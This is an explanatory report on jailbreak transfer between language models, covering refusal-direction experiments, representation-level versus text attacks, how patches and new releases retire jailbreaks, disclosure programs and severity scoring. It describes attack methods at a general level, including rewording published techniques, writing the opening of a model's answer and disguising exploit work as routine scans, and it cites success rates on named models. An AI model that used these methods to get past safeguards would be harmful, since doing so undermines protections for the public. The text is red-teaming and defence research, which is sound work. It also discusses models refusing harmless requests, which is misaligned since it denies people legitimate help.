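A measure that predicts well which jailbreaks succeed on one model might still explain little about why two models have different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues tested this by editing a model while it wrote its answers. For each jailbreak prompt, they set the model's position along its own refusal direction to match the same prompt's relative position in a model from another training run. If this position were all that mattered, the jailbreaks that worked on the other model would also work on the edited one.

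The edit raised the correlation between the two models' weaknesses from about 0.82 to 0.90. Two models with the same base have a correlation of about 0.98, so the edit closed 48% of the gap on average. When Chang and colleagues assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the two models' weaknesses became less alike than before. This is good causal evidence that the refusal direction accounts for a large part of the difference, at least in models with one billion parameters, but it leaves about half unexplained.

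Some of the rest may lie in parts of the refusal mechanism that a single direction doesn't capture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals of tasks the model can't do. Steering a model along any of these directions had a similar effect, so the directions seem to share a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal.

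### Attacks on text and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that transfer depends on where the attack acts. They prove this for a simplified model that turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and then computes its output with a set of weights w:

output = w · φ(x)

Rotating a model's representation and weights in the same way produces a second model. The two rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input. Any text that jailbreaks one must jailbreak the other, with the same effect.

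An attack on the representation itself, by contrast, can work on one model and fail on another that gives the same output. Suppose the output is a refusal score, and the first model has weights (1, 0) and a representation of (3, 2), giving a score of 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives the second model weights of (0, 1) and a representation of (−2, 3), so its score is also 3. An attacker who adds (−2, 0) to the first model's representation lowers its score to 1. Adding the same vector to the second model's representation changes it to (−4, 3) but leaves its score at 3.

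Real representations have thousands of numbers, and a random rotation in that many dimensions almost always sends a direction nearly perpendicular to where it started. The best attack on the first model points along w, so the share of its effect that survives on the second is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated version. This share is equally likely to be positive or negative and averages zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

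average size ≈ √(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of dimensions. For H = 4,096, a common size, this is √(2 / 12,868) ≈ 0.01247, or about 1.2% of the original effect. Half the time even that small remainder works against the attacker. By the bound that Gupta and colleagues prove, the chance that as much as 10% survives is less than one in 300 million.

A test of the idea on language models used optimised lists of numbers that go into a model in place of words. These attacks could jailbreak the model they were made for, though not consistently, and hardly ever worked on independently developed models with the same number of dimensions. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that had received different amounts and kinds of further training. When these versions processed the same text, their representations pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.9,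 compared with below 0.05 for independent models.

Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the refusal mechanism. The refusal directions of models from separate training runs were almost perpendicular, and erasing another run's direction from a model barely affected its refusals. When they first rotated that direction to align the two models, erasing it worked about 90% as well on average as erasing the model's own. Separately trained models may therefore share much the same refusal mechanism but encode it differently, as assumed in the simplified model. The rotation depended partly on the standard markers that surround every chat message, so the result may exaggerate how similar the models are in other respects.

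### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

This distinction may explain why image jailbreaks have rarely transferred between vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. In 2024, as Gupta and colleagues recount, teams led by Rylan Schaeffer and Javier Rando separately tried to transfer them. Almost none worked on a new model, even when the attackers had tuned the image on eight models at once. This was surprising because Carlini and colleagues had found working images for individual models every time they tried, and because images altered to fool one image classifier often fool others.

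In many vision-language models, an adapter converts the image into representations that go directly to the language model. Gupta and colleagues found that adapters in different models produced very different representations of the same image. They conclude that an image attack behaves like an attack on representations, even though the attacker changes only the image.

Their experiments support this. They tuned text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Attacks also transferred when they skipped the adapter and optimised the representations it passes to the language model. The adapter therefore seems to stop image attacks from transferring.

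The explanation has some weak points. A picture is an input, like text, so we can't tell from the theorem alone whether an image attack should transfer. Other researchers have also made image attacks that do transfer, for example by changing the picture in meaningful ways or tuning it for a single request. Transfer may fail mainly for images meant to unlock any harmful request.

The theorem also covers only models with identical behaviour. Real models behave differently, and text attacks often fail to transfer between them, as the rates below 2% on several commercial models showed. A text attack has some chance of transferring, but an attacker can't use the theorem to estimate that chance.

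### How the three explanations fit together

The neighbour measure and the theorem are consistent, even though the measure ignores rotations and the theorem depends on them. If one model's representations were an exact rotated copy of another's, each prompt would have the same neighbours in both, and the models' similarity would be 1. If their weights also differed by the same rotation, every text attack that worked on one would work on the other. Only attacks on the representations themselves would fail to transfer.

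Two models can be similar overall but differ in refusal geometry, placing the same request at different distances along their refusal directions. The same attack may then push the request far enough to avoid refusal in one model but not in the other. This would explain why the same templates were strong across the models in Chang and colleagues' study, while the template that worked on a given request varied from model to model.

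An attacker cannot use these findings to calculate a jailbreak for a closed model. Measuring similarity requires access to both models' representations, and measuring the push requires access to the target's, which users of a commercial service never see. Even with full access, the measurements only rank candidate jailbreaks by how likely they are to work.

### Gaps in safety training or flaws in representation

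Wei and colleagues blamed jailbreaks partly on gaps in refusal training, which they called mismatched generalisation. Based on their own results, Angell and colleagues think the problem is a deeper flaw in how models represent text in context.

If gaps in safety training alone caused these weaknesses, two models with the same safety training would have much the same weaknesses, and a developer could close the gaps by adding the right examples. If the cause is how models represent their inputs, models with similar representations should share weaknesses even when their safety training differs, and more refusal training should help less. For this reason, Angell and colleagues recommend relying on classifiers outside the model. Their view also implies that jailbreaks will transfer more easily between models if, as some researchers believe, more capable models come to represent the world in increasingly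 similar ways.

Chang and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the training-gap view. All the models in their main experiment had the same safety training, yet their weaknesses depended heavily on which base model they came from. Replacing the safety examples with other public ones barely changed the size of this effect.

Other evidence suggests that representations are also only part of the cause. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues found a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. In such cases, the failure is in the step from representing harm to refusing, which safety training is supposed to build.

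*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, found that different types of jailbreak move a model's representations in broadly similar directions. An adjustment derived from one type also made the model more resistant to others. This was true across attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation and attacks that exploit competing objectives, the two causes Wei and colleagues proposed. Both causes may therefore produce similar internal failures, which would let a developer defend against both at once.

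Both views are probably partly right. Safety training teaches a model to refuse the requests in the training examples and any others it represents as similar. Two models trained on the same examples can still have different gaps, because one may represent a disguised request as similar to those examples while the other doesn't. On this account, more safety training helps, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest, but a developer can't tell from the examples alone where the remaining gaps will be.

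The prediction that transfer will get easier has little support so far. Strings tuned to jailbreak a small Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test is confounded, though, because those two models might have represented the text much as Qwen did but resisted because of better safety training.

### Closed commercial systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, most of them small. Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for the best proprietary models, and Chang and colleagues studied models that are tiny by current standards. Many current models also reason before answering, which could change how they come to refuse.

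Commercial systems add filters, which these theories don't describe. An attack might transfer to the chat model and still fail because a classifier blocked it. When an attack fails this way, an outsider usually can't tell which part of the system stopped it.

The weaknesses two models share may vary with the language of the attack. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), one of the few studies to compare large commercial models, tested attacks by US participants using English and Mexican participants using Spanish. The success rate on GPT-5 was 18.1% in English and 11.2% in Spanish, while on Claude it was about 11% in both. Attacks that relied on wording did worse in Spanish, but those that relied on explicit images did better. The order of the models also changed between languages, so a test in English may be a poor guide to which models share weaknesses in Spanish.

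The earlier calculation for Fable 5 and Sol covered two extremes, unrelated weaknesses and identical ones. The small models in Chang and colleagues' study fell between these extremes, even when trained on different text, because they shared many weaknesses but often had different best attacks. If the same is true of Fable 5 and Sol, attacks that work on both would be rarer than attacks that work on either one, but much more common than if their weaknesses were unrelated. Their filters could make these shared attacks more or less common, depending on whether the two companies' classifiers miss the same things.

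## How fixes and new versions end an attack's use

A jailbreak for a commercial model can stop working at any time, because the developer can change the filters or the model without announcing it. How soon that happens depends largely on whether the developer hears about the attack. The attacker is set back further if the developer fixes the underlying weakness than if it only blocks one text.

### From discovery to the next version

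The usual cycle has five steps:

1. Someone finds an input that works.
2. The developer learns of it from a report, a public post or its own monitoring.
3. The developer blocks the exact text and close copies of it. This is quick, because a filter can do it without any change to the model.
4. The developer collects or generates variations on the attack and uses them to retrain a classifier or extend the model's refusal training.
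5. A new version of the model replaces the old one, with different training and often different filters.

The second step can go badly wrong, as it did with Claude Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that within days of the model's release in June, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off public access. Anthropic said it had only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, while the government said a highly credible partner had reported it.

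Anthropic later relaunched Fable 5 with a new classifier. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), a digest of security news, the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use that jailbreak. The figure covers one known attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks attacks Anthropic hadn't seen.

The fifth step can end an attack the developer never heard about. In Chang and colleagues' experiments on very small models, two models shared more of their reliable jailbreaks if they had the same base model than if their base models came from separate training runs. If large models behave similarly, an attacker's old jailbreaks are more likely to survive an update that only adds safety training than one that starts from a new base model. Either way, the attacker has to retest them all after each release.

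### Blocking a text and closing a weakness

Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched widely circulated prompts, so they took mechanisms from the published literature and put them into new words. The reworded techniques produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A specific prompt may therefore stop working soon after it becomes popular, while the idea behind it stays useful for much longer. How much a block hinders an attacker depends on how hard it is to find a replacement. On Grok 4.5, random search with FAR.AI's toolkit found a universal jailbreak for every $58 spent, so blocking one prompt achieves very little. On a system where a specialist needs seven hours to find a jailbreak, blocking one could mean another day's work for the attacker, unless a small change to the old prompt is enough.

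Developers can also try to block a whole class of attacks at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some methods can do this from a few examples. But a classifier learns from examples, as a model does in refusal training, and CNAS notes that no model generalises perfectly from its training data. The developer can't calculate which rewordings the repaired classifier will miss, and has to search for them much as an attacker would.

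Training against each known technique separately may not be enough. The prompt that jailbroke three of four frontier models in September 2025 combined techniques that others had already published. Pliny the Liberator independently developed a prompt with a similar framing that worked on GPT-5.2, so keeping a prompt secret doesn't stop someone else from having the same idea.

### Old attacks on newer models

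The September 2025 prompt also shows how an attack ages, because the researcher ran it unchanged on several generations of models, with the same 179 requests each time:

| Developer and setting | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, reasoning off | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% | Kimi K3: about 20% |
| Moonshot AI, reasoning on | Kimi K2.5: 23.5% | Kimi K3: 0% |
| Anthropic, reasoning off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about 100% | Claude Sonnet 5: 0% |
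| Meta, reasoning off | Llama 4 Maverick: about 100% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0% |

The Meta comparison partly reflects filters, because Muse Spark's service blocked 114 of the 179 attempts outright with reasoning off and all of them with reasoning on. Google's models improved less. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fully harmful answers to 26 of 29 cyber requests with reasoning off and 19 with it on, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave several. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

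In late 2025, Grok 4 was among the models this prompt jailbroke most reliably, but Grok 4.5 produced only one partly complete harmful answer. The improvement seems to be in the model itself, because the prompt still got past the Grok models' outer filter every time. That filter blocked 30% to 41% of the same requests when the researcher sent them without the prompt. SpaceXAI may have fixed this jailbreak, but the company hasn't confirmed it.

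Yet 385 of FAR.AI's 500 expert variants were universal jailbreaks on this same Grok 4.5. Someone who tested it only with the old prompt would have concluded that it was well defended. When a known attack fails on a new version, that attack has probably stopped working there, but the version may still be vulnerable to others.

Something similar happened with Kimi. When K3 reasoned before answering, it identified the old prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of cases. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, and *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) describes a different attack on it. The model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of direct requests, but to as many as 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time. This isn't a regression in the strict sense, because the two tests used different attacks.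 Grok is a clearer example of regression, since FAR.AI's random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

Some old attacks still work on new models without any rewording. FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unmodified on the new model. Even a widely available jailbreak stops working only if the developer does something about it.

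DeepSeek later commissioned an outside evaluation of an updated version, V4 Pro 0813. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the evaluators designed and ran the tests themselves, DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings, and the fee didn't depend on the results. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the evaluators found the new version safer than the previous one but still fragile against attempts to bypass its protections.

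Public jailbreaks are an unreliable way to compare model versions, because a developer may have trained the newer model on those exact texts. To avoid this, Gray Swan keeps its test items private and runs them on each new release. Many of its attacks come from public red-teaming competitions, so they reflect what people try. A lower score on a private test is better evidence that a developer has fixed a weakness, provided the items don't leak.

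### Weaknesses that developers can't or won't repair

A developer can't recall the weights of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. Anyone with a copy of the original DeepSeek-V4-Pro can keep running it after a safer version comes out, and the public jailbreak for it will work for as long as they do. A business that hosts its own copy has to install the safer version itself, and an attacker has good reason not to.

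With a closed model, the obstacle is often the cost to legitimate users. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, mostly help attackers. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are also part of a security professional's job. Anthropic expects to block these until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.
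- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, mostly help defenders. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security patches, should go through, though the classifiers block some by mistake.

An attacker might disguise exploit development as a routine scan. Anthropic could stop the attack by blocking more scans, but that would also turn away more defenders. Checking users' identities could be a better fix, because an attacker's request and a defender's may differ only in who sends them.

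In published error rates, GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe answers to severe biology prompts slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused many more harmless biology requests. Per thousand requests of each kind, it handled 15 more harmful ones safely and refused 72 more harmless ones. If harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 1,000 to one, GPT-5.5 would refuse about 4,800 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one it handles safely. This calculation shows only how quickly harmless refusals add up, because it compares two different models on deliberately difficult prompts.

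Better classifiers can reduce the number of ordinary messages refused by mistake. Anthropic's first practical Constitutional Classifiers refused an extra 3,800 ordinary messages in a million, while the January 2026 version refused 500. A fix that was too disruptive with one generation of filters may therefore be practical with the next.

A jailbreak test alone can't detect whether a model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models keep refusing harmful requests under common attacks.

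### How developers learn of attacks

Developers find some jailbreaks themselves and learn of others from government testers, such as the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examine models before release. They also pay outside researchers, through bug bounties, for jailbreaks the researchers find. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement among members to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks.

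In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that this system fails most outside researchers, first because many developers have no proper channel for reports. They wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

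They also object to the secrecy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement that covers even attacks the company has fixed. If an attack works on several companies' models, it isn't clear that someone who reports it to one company may then warn the others. A researcher who won't sign has no safe alternative, because posting a powerful attack publicly would let criminals use it before anyone could block it.

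Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. They also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages some companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but reports could also go unanswered because safety teams are overworked.

Google says a disclosure program isn't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found no way to describe an attack method and no guarantee of a response. They also dispute that fixes take so long. The two sides may mean different things by a fix, since blocking a known attack can be quick while closing the weakness behind it is not. But a developer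 has to know about an attack to block it, so Google's argument is a weak reason for not accepting reports.

Anthropic has gone some way towards giving them what they want. Its newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone, requires no non-disclosure agreement, and lets researchers report the same attack to other companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But it doesn't pay researchers, and it doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons.

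Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to run a paid reporting channel all year, publish its grading criteria and limit its secrecy rules. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, alert every affected company at once and allow publication after a fixed delay. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. Both search for jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from better channels, but most of their complaints are about published rules that anyone can check.

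A description of a jailbreak may still help attackers after the fix, because they can reword the idea or try it on another model. This weakens the comparison with software, where publishing the details of a corrected error does little harm to people who install the update. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly allow for this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential and letting researchers describe their work only in general terms.

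### Grading an attack's severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because the two sides had no common scale for rating jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed one, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates a jailbreak's capability gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

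These criteria closely resemble three of the four in the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic had published in July with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under that draft, an assessor asks:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks or targets does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
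- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors can't lower the provisional level, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no fix in sight.

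Labeling a jailbreak "universal" or not answers only the second question. A jailbreak that worked on every cyber request but gave attackers nothing beyond their existing tools would be universal and still get level 0. An assessor could give a high rating to a jailbreak that worked on only one target, despite its score of 0 for breadth, if it exposed an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use.

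The level can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same result would get level 0. Publishing an attack counts toward a higher level, because an attack that anyone can look up gets the full score for availability.

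Anthropic's draft counts tasks and targets, but it doesn't count how many companies' models an attack works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty program for AI models, does:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3Q)

Here V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models, S the share of subjects the attack works on, and Q the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, an attack affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, and scores 6.95. If fixes reduced this to two companies and five models, the score would fall only to 6.15. An attack that worked on one of the ten models, but on all three subjects with perfect answers, would score 6.65. Because such different attacks get similar scores, a developer can't tell from the total whether to warn its competitors, so the separate parts need to be published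 too.

CNAS would add a measure of depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts as an agent. Depth matters most for long hacking operations. CNAS also wants US government agencies to reproduce each reported attack and its variants and test them on models from other companies. This would address a problem that remains with any scale as long as developers use it to rate their own models.
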